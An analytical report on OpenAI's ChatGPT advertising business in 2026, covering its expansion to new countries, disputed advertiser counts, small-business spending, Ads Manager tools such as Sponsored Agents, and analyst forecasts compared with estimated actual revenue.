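On September 23, OpenAI began showing ads in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Taiwan. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*, said businesses could use Ads Manager or buy through OpenAI's sales team, technology partners and agencies including Dentsu, Havas Media, Omnicom Media, Publicis Groupe and WPP. Some local reports gave the start date as September 24, probably because of the time difference with the United States.

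The legal-entity rule makes Singapore useful to larger companies, many of which run their Asian business from there. Rijo noted that a regional office registered in Singapore and a shop registered in Vietnam could both now buy ads directly.

On October 21, OpenAI added 26 countries, for a total of 89. Fourteen of them were in Latin America, where ads had previously run only in Brazil and Mexico, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026). Local businesses in at least some of the 26 could probably use Ads Manager soon afterwards. OpenAI's table of minimum budgets now includes the currencies of Chile, Colombia, Peru, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa, countries that were not on the earlier list of 63.

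Businesses in most of these countries have little evidence to help them decide whether to advertise. Rijo wrote in September that almost no public data showed how the ads performed outside the United States and the UK. A shop in Jakarta could open an account on the first day, but it would have to find out for itself what a click cost and whether visitors bought anything.

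## August to November 2026: who the advertisers are and how many are small

OpenAI has commented once on how much small firms matter to its ad business, writing in its August 31 announcement that small and medium-sized businesses (SMBs) "now represent a material share of the business". It gave no percentage or definition, and "the business" could refer to revenue, advertisers or campaigns.

Reuters and tbreak both reported the claim as a share of the whole ads business. No outlet appears to have reported a separate SMB share of US revenue. OpenAI said that advertisers outside the United States brought in "a growing share of revenue", but gave no figure.

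OpenAI's claim must mainly describe the United States and a few other early markets. Small businesses in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa got access to Ads Manager only on the day OpenAI made the claim, when American ones had been using the tool for almost four months.

Accountants often start from 5% when judging whether an item in a company's accounts is material. That convention doesn't apply to a blog post, so OpenAI's SMB share could be 5% or 40%. Reuters noted that OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public. The prospectus may eventually include more detail, though companies don't always break down revenue by customer size.

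### OpenAI's advertiser counts

OpenAI said in August that "tens of thousands of advertisers" were using ChatGPT ads. MediaPost's *The AI Advertising Tipping Point* (2026) reported more than 20,000 advertisers for early September and more than 60,000 for early October. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) dated the 60,000 figure to October 7. On October 21, OpenAI wrote that over 100,000 advertisers "have run campaigns on ChatGPT" since the February launch.

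Two outside firms have published much lower numbers. Adthena counted 7,378 advertisers in one week of July. PPC Land reported that Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm, counted about 1,200 advertisers that spent money on ChatGPT ads in the United States in August.

| Period | Advertisers | Whose count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | More than 600 | OpenAI | The US trial |
| July 13–20 | 7,378 | Adthena | One week, worldwide |
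| August | About 1,200 | Sensor Tower | One month, US only |
| August 31 | "Tens of thousands" | OpenAI | Worldwide, apparently current users |
| October 7 | 60,000 | Reported by MediaPost | Worldwide, basis unclear |
| October 21 | Over 100,000 | OpenAI | Everyone who had run a campaign since February |

The October 21 total is cumulative, so it counts Cleverly, the agency that paused its campaign after 57 clicks, the same as a retailer that advertises every day. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that all these advertisers "now use" the platform, which OpenAI's wording doesn't support, and put the August figure at 20,000. The News International kept closer to OpenAI's wording, writing that the advertisers had launched campaigns since the test began.

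The distinction affects how fast the business seems to be growing. The count rose by about 1,100 advertisers a day between the end of August and October 7, then by almost 2,900 a day over the next two weeks. OpenAI had just opened Ads Manager in Southeast Asia and Taiwan, so some of the acceleration is probably real. But if the earlier figures covered only active advertisers and the last one covered everyone who had ever tried the ads, part of the jump came from counting differently.

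MediaPost's projections are sensitive to short-term changes because they assume the latest pace will continue. On October 12, it expected more than 500,000 advertisers within a year. On October 22, after two busy weeks, it expected more than a million in less than a year.

It's also unclear what OpenAI counts as one advertiser. Adthena found that the sign-up form offers a choice of "Business or Individual", so a person selling candles from home and a company the size of Ford could each count as one. A company that needs separate accounts for subsidiaries in two countries might count twice.

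### Why outside firms find fewer advertisers

PPC Land warned against comparing Adthena's count directly with Sensor Tower's, because Adthena's covers a week worldwide and Sensor Tower's covers a month in the United States. But the United States alone accounted for 60.1% of Adthena's total, or about 4,400 advertisers. That is still nearly four times Sensor Tower's figure, even though Adthena's count covers a shorter, earlier period in a market that was growing quickly.

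Most of the gap must therefore come from how the firms collect their data. Sensor Tower tracks the ads that a panel of people receive on their devices and estimates the rest with statistical models. It warns that its figures may not accurately represent any particular advertiser.

A panel easily misses small buyers. Suppose a panel records one in every 50,000 ads shown (an invented rate). The fence supplier spends $750 a month, which buys about 19,000 impressions at $39 per thousand. The panel would miss the supplier entirely in about two months out of three. A bank that spends $500,000 at the same price gets 12.8 million impressions, and the panel would record its ads about 256 times. If the supplier shows its ads only in Denver, the panel can record them only if it has members there.

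Sensor Tower's panel seems to have missed some larger advertisers too. The company found that the number of US advertisers grew by an average of 43% a month from May to August. At that rate, 1,200 advertisers in August implies about 410 in May, fewer than the 600 or more that OpenAI had reported in March, when the trial was still for large brands. Some of those brands may have stopped advertising by May, but it would be odd for the total to shrink just as OpenAI opened the tool to everyone.

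Sensor Tower's figure of 1,200 is a poor estimate of how many businesses advertise on ChatGPT. Its data is more useful for tracking bigger spenders, whose ads its panelists see often.

### Spending by industry

Sensor Tower also estimated how US spending on ChatGPT ads divided among industries.

| Industry | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail | 37% | 21% |
| Software | 13% | 16% |
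| Financial services | 2% | 13% |
| Travel | 5% | 11% |
| Health and wellness | 1% | 5% |
| Everything else | 42% | 34% |

Retail was still the largest category in August, but financial services had grown fastest. Four of the ten biggest spenders that month were financial companies. In April, the only financial company in the top 100 had been Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software.

A simple explanation for the growth in financial advertisers is that OpenAI kept most of them out until it relaxed its rules in June and July. PPC Land suggested that they had been waiting for better tools to measure results, which may also have contributed. Financial advertisers need OpenAI's approval, so this growth is unlikely to have come from very small firms.

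Retailers almost certainly spent more in August than in April, even though their share of spending fell, because other industries increased their spending faster. PPC Land pointed out that Sensor Tower published only percentages, which don't show whether retail spending rose or fell in dollars. But it could have fallen only if total US spending grew by less than 76% from April to August. OpenAI's ad revenue was running at about ten times its late-March pace by the end of August, and for most of that time ads had reached only a few countries outside the US.

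OpenAI also had more ad space to sell, so new advertisers could buy ads without displacing the early ones. Sensor Tower estimates that the number of ads per user per hour spent in ChatGPT's US mobile app rose 163% between April and August.

These percentages don't show how much of the spending came from small businesses. "Shopping and retail" includes both Target and a one-person online shop, and "software" includes both Adobe and a startup with three employees. The list of top spenders is better evidence of who the largest advertisers are, but Sensor Tower didn't publish the top ten's share of total spending.

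### Why many small advertisers can bring in little of the money

In late March, OpenAI's ad revenue was running at about $8.3 million a month from some 600 advertisers, or nearly $14,000 each. By the end of August, it was $83 million a month. Divided among 20,000 advertisers, that is about $4,200 each, 70% less. On average, the newcomers were spending much less than the brands in the trial, as one would expect if many of them were small.

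An average doesn't show how uneven the spending is. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown by advertiser size, so the next table shows three guesses at what each small advertiser spent, assuming 18,000 of those 20,000 advertisers were small.

| Average monthly spending per small advertiser | Total from 18,000 of them | Share of $83 million |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $5.4 million | 6.5% |
| $750 | $13.5 million | 16% |
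| $2,000 | $36 million | 43% |

In the middle row, nine in ten advertisers are small, but they bring in less than a sixth of the money because the other 2,000 each spend about $35,000 a month. The $750 is a full month at the US minimum of $25 a day, and many small firms run ads for only part of a month. OpenAI could fairly call any of these shares "material".

SMB also includes medium-sized businesses. If 1,000 of them each spent $20,000 on ads a month, they would supply $20 million a month, or 24% of the total. OpenAI's statement would then be true even if its smallest customers spent almost nothing.

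OpenAI also said in August that most campaigns used click-based or outcome-based bidding. Small firms mostly buy this way, but the figure is a count of campaigns, so a $175 campaign counts the same as a $175,000 one.

### Advertising credits

To attract small firms, OpenAI has tried to make the ads cheaper to test and less work to run.

A new advertiser on the US minimum budget has to pay for 20 days of ads before getting the $500 credit offered on OpenAI's sign-up page, which then covers another 20 days. AdExchanger reported in early September that many advertisers had received credits over several months, and compared using them to paying with a gift card.

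OpenAI told AdExchanger that its $1 billion run rate excludes free ad credits, which makes the revenue figure more credible. Credits may still inflate other numbers. The 100,000 advertisers that have run a campaign may include some that used only free credit. Sensor Tower's panel tracks ads rather than payments, so its spending estimates may include some ads that nobody paid for.

Credits can also mislead the advertiser. If clicks cost $4 each and a credit covers half of the fence supplier's first $1,000 of ads, the supplier gets 250 clicks for $500 of its own money, or $2 each. A click is worth $3.46 to the supplier, so the test looks profitable. But the supplier should judge the test at the full $4 price, because it will lose 54 cents on every click once the credit runs out.

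### Connections to Shopify and HubSpot

On September 16, OpenAI announced connections to two services that many smaller companies use. Shopify, which provides software for running online shops, became OpenAI's first ecommerce partner. HubSpot, which provides software for keeping records of customers and sales leads, became its first customer relationship management (CRM) partner.

A shop can connect its Shopify store to Ads Manager. Li's *OpenAI扩展ChatGPT广告AI功能，测试全新广告互动形式*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that OpenAI planned to offer the Shopify app outside the United States from September 23. Schwartz reported that OpenAI's weekly email to advertisers listed the international version as available in late October.

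Online shops can also upload a product feed, a file that lists what they sell. OpenAI's *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds* explains that Ads Manager creates ads from the feed, so a shop doesn't have to write one for each product. OpenAI says these have been among the best-performing ads in ChatGPT, but gives no figures. The feed may not be the reason they perform well, since retailers that already keep a detailed catalog may be better at selling online anyway.

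In August, OpenAI added a carousel format, which shows several products from a feed in one ad. Sensor Tower estimated that carousels made up about 23% of ChatGPT ads on US desktops in the second half of that month. The format helps shops that sell many products more than businesses that sell one service.

HubSpot suits firms that sell through conversations. A firm can link its ChatGPT Ads account to HubSpot, then create campaigns, read reports and track returns there alongside its other advertising. Orange Marketing, an agency, described this connection in July, two months before OpenAI's announcement. A roofing company, for example, may take six weeks to turn an inquiry into a contract. If HubSpot already holds that customer's record, the owner has a better chance of tracing the job to an ad than with clicks alone.

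In early September, Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till told AdExchanger that Ads Manager had no way to manage several advertisers in one place. A local agency with 30 small clients would have had to manage each one separately.

### Ads written by prompt

A new advertiser can already give Ads Manager its website address and get a draft of its first ad. The September tools also let advertisers create ads by writing a few prompts in ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product. Li, citing Bloomberg, reported that advertisers could also set up, change and analyze campaigns in ordinary language. They supply a website or a short marketing brief, and the system proposes a campaign, then recommends text and images that fit the landing page and the advertiser's goal.

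By late November, OpenAI's *Campaign setup* help index also listed an Ads Manager plugin. It lets an advertiser create and manage ads from inside ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ask how a campaign is doing. It can also do "recommendation-only" reviews, which suggest changes without making them. The fence supplier could ask why last week's clicks cost more and get a list of things to try. But Ads Manager doesn't show advertisers what their competitors bid, so the plugin's explanation may be a guess, as the owner's would be.

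Early in the year, Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, had told a podcast that businesses could make ads by prompting ChatGPT instead of hiring an agency. PPC Land found deep skepticism in the industry. Anthony Higman predicted in a reply on X that the AI would recommend preselected settings that "are designed to drain their ad budget".

Higman was being sarcastic and offered no evidence, but OpenAI does have a conflict of interest, because it earns more when advertisers spend more. In August it made Maximize results the default for eligible new ad groups, and that option sets no limit on the price of a click. No published test appears to show whether the OpenAI assistant's advice favors OpenAI. An owner can reduce the risk by deciding on a maximum bid before asking the assistant anything.

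One of the September tools, which Li described as optional, rewrites ads after the advertiser has finished them. It adjusts an ad's title and description to fit the conversation and translates them into the user's preferred language. A hotel in Lisbon that can't afford a translator could use it to advertise in Korean. But the hotel's owner may not be able to read the Korean version, and a small change in the wording of "free cancellation until Friday" can misstate the hotel's terms.

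By late October, OpenAI was switching on a set of "creative enhancements" automatically, according to Schwartz. The set may include this text tool. Advertisers can manage the enhancements in Ads Manager, so an owner who wants to approve every word can check the settings there.

### Sponsored Agents

The most unusual part of the September 16 announcement was Sponsored Agents, which let users chat with a business's agent. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that ChatGPT labels these conversations and keeps them separate from its own answers and from the chat where the ad appeared. Users can ask follow-up questions, then follow a link to the business's website.

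The renter with the patio could ask the fence supplier's agent whether freestanding panels would survive a windy winter. With an ordinary ad, the renter would have to click through to the website and search it, or phone during opening hours. A small firm with nobody to answer questions in the evening could benefit more from such an agent than a chain with a call center.

A small business has more to lose than a large one if its agent is wrong. An agent that gives an old price or promises a delivery date the supplier can't meet leaves the owner with an angry customer. A large company can assign someone to test its agent and read the conversations, but the owner of a small shop has to find time to do it.

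In September, OpenAI was testing Sponsored Agents only with selected advertisers in the United States. In late October, its *Support & Resources* help index still described them as being in "early access". By late November, OpenAI had added a guide to building, testing and publishing an agent in Ads Manager and attaching it to an "eligible campaign". Some advertisers could therefore set one up themselves by then, but small businesses could not yet count on having access.

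The other tools were further along. OpenAI had released the Shopify and HubSpot connections, and the plugin had its own setup guide.

### The smaller companies that OpenAI names

OpenAI has shown interest in small businesses but has named few that use its ad tool. The customer it quotes on its sign-up page is Newegg, a large retailer.

OpenAI mentioned three more advertisers on October 5, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). One was WeightWatchers, which is not a small local business. The others were Portland Leather, a leather goods brand, and Dose, a wellness brand. OpenAI didn't describe the size of either brand, so it's unclear whether it would count them as SMBs.

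Its evidence for Portland Leather was that 93% of visitors from ChatGPT ads were new. For Dose, the measurement company WorkMagic reported a statistically significant increase in purchases, and 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. The Dose result is stronger evidence that the ads caused sales than the returns OpenAI cited in August. But the announcement didn't include the size of the increase or what Dose spent on the ads, so another small brand can't tell whether they made money.

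Marketing agencies that buy ChatGPT ads for themselves are easier to find, because writing about advertising is part of their work. A plumber who spends $500 on ChatGPT ads has little reason to publish the results, and a panel is unlikely to record the ads.

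## June to December 2026: what analysts expected and what the revenue showed

OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on April 9. OpenAI had then been selling ads for two months, and its latest figure for ad revenue was an annualized run rate of $100 million.

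The targets are based on OpenAI's products having 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, a little more than twice the 1.2 billion that ChatGPT had in October 2026. That works out to about $36 in ad revenue per weekly user in 2030, compared with about $2 under the 2026 target. Most of the growth therefore has to come from earning about 17 times as much from each user.

### EMARKETER's forecast for US chatbots

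Nate Elliott, principal analyst for AI in marketing and commerce at the research firm EMARKETER, published a much lower forecast on June 4. He expected advertisers to spend less than $1 billion on chatbot ads in the United States in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030. PPC Land (2026) described the three kinds of AI advertising that he counted:

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Search-adjacent | Ordinary search ads beside AI summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews |
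| Conversational search | Ads inside a search engine's chatbot, such as Google's AI Mode or Bing Copilot Search |
| Chatbots | Ads inside ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini |

Elliott forecast that the three together would grow from $32.03 billion in 2026 to $68.25 billion in 2030. More than 80% of the 2026 total was search-adjacent, and Elliott expected chatbots to make up only about 8% of the 2030 total. The search-adjacent category can grow even if advertisers spend no more, because an ordinary Google ad counts toward it whenever Google puts an AI summary on the same page.

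The $5.41 billion covers only the United States, whereas OpenAI's $100 billion is worldwide. Elliott accounted for this on LinkedIn, writing that OpenAI's target implied about $50 billion from the US, roughly ten times what he expected all chatbots to earn there. The "90% short" in a July EMARKETER headline comes from this comparison. The gap would be wider if Copilot and Gemini took some of the $5.41 billion.

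Some coverage mixed these figures up. TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) described the $5.41 billion as a global figure and applied the 90% shortfall to OpenAI's 2026 target. According to EMARKETER's *Openai Trends & Statistics*, the shortfall was for 2030.

### Few places to put an ad

One of Elliott's three reasons for his low forecast was that a chatbot has less room for ads than a page of search results. By his analysis, chatbots would need an ad on nearly every commercial answer just to earn what EMARKETER forecast.

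SE Ranking's July test fits that argument. Since 26% of its commercial prompts already had an ad, putting one on every prompt would have meant less than four times as many ads. To increase ad revenue further, OpenAI would have needed more questions from users, more ads per answer or higher prices.

A shortage of ad space doesn't seem to have limited OpenAI's ad sales in 2026. In November it was bringing in Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused space, which it wouldn't need to do if it had more buyers than space. OpenAI has still been looking for more space, through shared placements and ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

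Elliott's limit is more likely to matter later, if there are enough advertisers to fill every ad slot. OpenAI would then have to decide how many ads its users will put up with, and it has promised to put their trust ahead of revenue.

### Falling prices

Elliott also expected ads to get cheaper. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price of a thousand impressions had dropped from $60 to $25 within weeks of the launch. EMARKETER expected it to fall to about $15 by 2030.

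The $60 price is a poor starting point for a trend because OpenAI set it before it had an auction. The prices that advertisers reported later don't all show a decline from $25. Floyd Blaikie's campaign, for example, averaged about $64, though the average across all advertisers could be much lower.

Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower revenue. OpenAI's ad revenue run rate rose tenfold between late March and the end of August. If the average price fell from $60 to $25 over the same months, OpenAI must have been showing 24 times as many ads by the end.

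Ad prices matter most when combined with the shortage of ad space. The table shows how many ads per weekly user OpenAI would have to show each day to earn $100 billion a year from 2.75 billion users.

| Average price per thousand impressions | Ads per weekly user per day |
|---|---|
| $60 | 1.7 |
| $25 | 4.0 |
| $15 | 6.6 |

The people who see ads would have to see more than this, since many weekly users don't open ChatGPT every day and most paying subscribers get no ads. In March, fewer than 20% of users saw any ads on a given day. If EMARKETER is right about the price, ChatGPT would have to show far more ads than it did then for OpenAI to meet its target.

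Elliott's price forecast would help small advertisers. At $15 per thousand impressions and SE Ranking's click rate of 1.3%, a click would cost about $1.15. A shop that sells to 2% of its visitors and earns $60 on each sale makes an average of $1.20 per visitor before ad costs, so it could just afford that price but would lose money at $3 a click.

### Google's hold on AI use

According to PPC Land, the reason Elliott stressed most was that people would do most of their AI searching and chatting on Google. EMARKETER found that people who use AI also search more often than people who don't. In May, Google redesigned its search box to take longer questions, pictures and files. Elliott said on an EMARKETER podcast that Google would win by convincing people they didn't need to go elsewhere for AI answers.

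Google's results support him up to a point. Its revenue from search and related products grew 19% to $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But ChatGPT's ads had been running for less than two months of that quarter, and most businesses couldn't buy them yet. Google's search business was therefore still growing despite people's use of ChatGPT, but the results don't show how advertisers would divide their money once they could buy ads on both.

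Elliott also wrote on LinkedIn that "Search monetized because users were already in commercial retrieval mode." Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix code or draft an email isn't shopping. In Kaiser and Schulze's working paper, shops made far less per visit from ChatGPT ads than from Google search ads, which is consistent with Elliott's argument. The opposing argument, which Axios set out in April, is that chatbot users often state exactly what they want, while Google and Meta have to infer much of it.

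Google could keep most of the market and still leave ChatGPT with far more than Elliott expects. A fifth of EMARKETER's $68.25 billion would be $13.7 billion, two and a half times the $5.41 billion it forecasts for all chatbots. A forecast that low depends on Elliott being right about ad prices and the space available for ads, as well as Google's strength.

### The $100 billion forecasts

On April 14, the bank Barclays projected that ChatGPT's ads would bring in $2.4 billion in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030. PPC Land reported that Barclays' model assumed a rapid recovery in the price per thousand impressions and growth in the number of questions people ask. These assumptions contradict two of Elliott's. More questions would make room for more ads without putting more in each answer, and higher prices would increase the revenue from each ad.

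There are reasons for both assumptions. Advertisers pay more for ads when they can see that the ads lead to sales, which was hard to see on ChatGPT until OpenAI released its tracking tools in May. But better measurement raises prices only if the ads lead to sales, and most of the advertisers in the working paper had no sales from ChatGPT ads.

Barclays' numbers are also very close to OpenAI's own, which Axios had published five days earlier, so the two forecasts may not be independent. Elliott attributed the high forecasts for chatbots to "lazy forecasting, and obvious ulterior motives" in a LinkedIn post.

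New Street Research, which analyzes companies for investors, ended a series on scenarios for OpenAI's ads by projecting revenue of more than $100 billion in less than four years. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reported the projection on July 10 and called it "remarkably bullish". Taken literally, it means OpenAI would reach its 2030 target slightly early. As with Barclays' forecast, users would have to see several ads a day if prices don't recover.

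The optimists' case depends heavily on self-serve buying because it requires millions of advertisers. No sales team could handle that many, but a tool that drafts ads and takes card payments could. OpenAI's advertisers spent an average of roughly $4,200 each in August, equivalent to $50,000 a year. At that rate, reaching $100 billion a year would take about two million advertisers, 20 times as many as had run a campaign by October 21. If each spent only the US minimum of $25 a day, OpenAI would need 11 million.

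WPP Media, part of the agency group WPP, also projects $100 billion for 2030, but its figure covers all generative AI ads worldwide, not just OpenAI's. Axios reported that much of the money would probably go to OpenAI and Google. If WPP Media is right, OpenAI would need the entire market to reach its target.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | Its own ad revenue, worldwide | $2.5 billion | $100 billion |
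| Barclays | ChatGPT ads | $2.4 billion | $102 billion |
| New Street Research | OpenAI's ads | Not given | Over $100 billion |
| WPP Media | All generative AI ads, worldwide | Not given | $100 billion |
| EMARKETER | All AI ads, US only | $32.03 billion | $68.25 billion |
| EMARKETER | Chatbot ads, US only | Under $1 billion | $5.41 billion |

EMARKETER's projection includes search ads beside AI summaries. If WPP Media's does too, the two projections, $68 billion in the United States and $100 billion worldwide, could both be right. OpenAI's target isn't consistent with either projection.

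### Reactions to the $1 billion run rate

When OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate on August 31, EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) said in its headline that the 2026 target was "within closer reach". The article credited click pricing, Ads Manager, new countries and the push for small businesses, and suggested holiday spending could also help.

Elliott, quoted in the same article, disagreed with the headline. He said OpenAI had built its ad business "with amazing speed" but was on course to miss its goals "by a country mile". He thought a run rate of $1 billion eight months into the year made $2.5 billion in actual revenue "all but impossible".

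Digiday estimated that OpenAI had probably booked about $330 million from January to August, assuming revenue climbed steadily to $83 million a month. OpenAI still needed almost $2.17 billion, or more than $541 million a month from September to December. Digiday calculated that the run rate would have to reach roughly $12 billion by the end of the year.

The $12 billion figure comes from assuming that monthly revenue rises evenly from $83 million to $1 billion, which averages about $541 million a month and ends at an annual run rate of $12 billion. OpenAI would have had to grow twelvefold in four months, after taking five months to grow tenfold from a much smaller base.

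Digiday's $330 million is probably too high, because it corresponds to revenue growing in a straight line from zero on January 1. OpenAI didn't start selling ads until February 9, and in late March it was making only about $8 million a month. If revenue in the early months was lower, the target is even harder to reach.

Digiday calculated that the business would have to grow by 216% a year, more than tripling annually, to reach the 2030 figure. It thought the first six months proved that advertisers wanted the product, but that OpenAI would have to keep up the pace for years.

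In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, concluded that OpenAI's growth differed from the early growth of Google and Facebook, though OpenAI was clearly hoping to repeat their success. Google passed $100 billion a year in ad revenue in 2018, 18 years after it launched its own self-serve tool, and OpenAI aims to reach that figure in less than five.

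### The run rate after Cyber Monday

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave newer figures at an AI industry event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports her saying that annualized ad revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after the spike around Cyber Monday, November 30.

The $2 billion is the better guide to the underlying business. Shops advertise heavily around Cyber Monday and bid against each other for the same space, so the number of ads and their prices tend to rise. Calculating a run rate from those days means treating every week of the year as if it were like that one. EconoTimes noted that nobody had yet verified whether the pace would last.

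The significance of the $3 billion run rate also depends on how many days of revenue Friar used to calculate it. That rate is about $58 million a week, compared with $38 million at a $2 billion rate. If the spike lasted only a week, it brought OpenAI about $19 million extra, very little compared with a target of $2.5 billion.

### An estimate of 2026 revenue

OpenAI hasn't published its ad revenue for the year, but the four run rates allow a rough estimate. The low case below assumes that revenue grew by a constant percentage between the known dates, which puts more of the growth late in each period. It also assumes that revenue returned to the $2 billion pace immediately after the holiday spike. The high case assumes straight-line growth and a $3 billion pace from November 21 to the end of the year. Both cases assume that the holiday period began on November 21.

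| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | Up to $100 million | $6 million | $13 million |
| March 27 to August 31 | $100 million to $1 billion | $169 million | $238 million |
| September 1 to November 20 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $320 million | $333 million |
| November 21 to December 31 | $2 billion or $3 billion | $225 million | $337 million |
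| Total | | $720 million | $921 million |

OpenAI's ads will therefore probably bring in $700 million to $950 million in 2026, about a third of the $2.5 billion target. Replacing the first two rows with Digiday's $330 million raises the high case to only about $1 billion. To reach the target, OpenAI would have to make at least $1.7 billion in December alone, about seven times the monthly revenue at a $3 billion annual run rate.

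Elliott was right about the 2026 target, and Barclays' forecast for the year was too high by about the same amount as OpenAI's. Elliott's own 2026 forecast also looks sound. Even if all of ChatGPT's ad revenue had come from the United States, the U.S. total would probably have been under $1 billion, though his forecast also covers Copilot and Gemini.

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company told investors that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. On the assumptions above, ads supplied $200 million to $240 million of that, or about 2%. TechSpot reported in July that OpenAI expected ads to provide a third of its revenue in the future.

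### The later targets after the first year

OpenAI could still reach its 2027 target of $11 billion despite missing the 2026 target by so much. If its run rate starts at $3 billion, it would need to double about every 16 weeks through 2027. If the run rate falls back to $2 billion after the holidays, it would need to double about every 13 weeks. In the autumn, the run rate took roughly 12 weeks to grow from $1 billion to $2 billion.

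OpenAI is also ahead of the path Digiday laid out in August, in which ad revenue reaches $3.16 billion in 2027 on the way to $100 billion. But that path puts most of the growth in later years, and to meet its own targets, OpenAI needs more of it sooner.

Growth was already slowing in percentage terms, which counts against the optimistic forecasts. Between late March and the end of August, the run rate doubled about every seven weeks. Growth in 2026 was also helped by two steps OpenAI can't repeat, opening Ads Manager to small businesses and to the first 89 countries.

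Elliott's 2030 forecast looks less secure than his 2026 forecast. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its ad revenue comes from the United States, but Adthena found in July that about 60% of advertisers were there. If the same share applies to revenue, ChatGPT's annualized US ad revenue was $1.2 billion before the holidays and $1.8 billion after Cyber Monday. It would need to grow by only 32% to 46% a year, a sharp slowdown from 2026, to reach the forecast $5.41 billion in 2030, even with nothing from Copilot or Gemini. As of early December, Elliott didn't appear to have revised the forecast or commented on Friar's figures.

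A sharp slowdown is quite possible, though. Many advertisers were trying the ads for the first time in 2026, some with money set aside for experiments. Their spending counts toward the run rate whether or not the ads worked. If most of them lost money, they will stop, and OpenAI will have to replace them before it can grow. In July, EMARKETER advised marketers to test the ads but to wait for more reliable evidence of which sales the ads caused before spending more. The number of 2026 advertisers still buying in the spring of 2027, after the holiday season, will be better evidence for judging the 2030 forecasts than another run rate.
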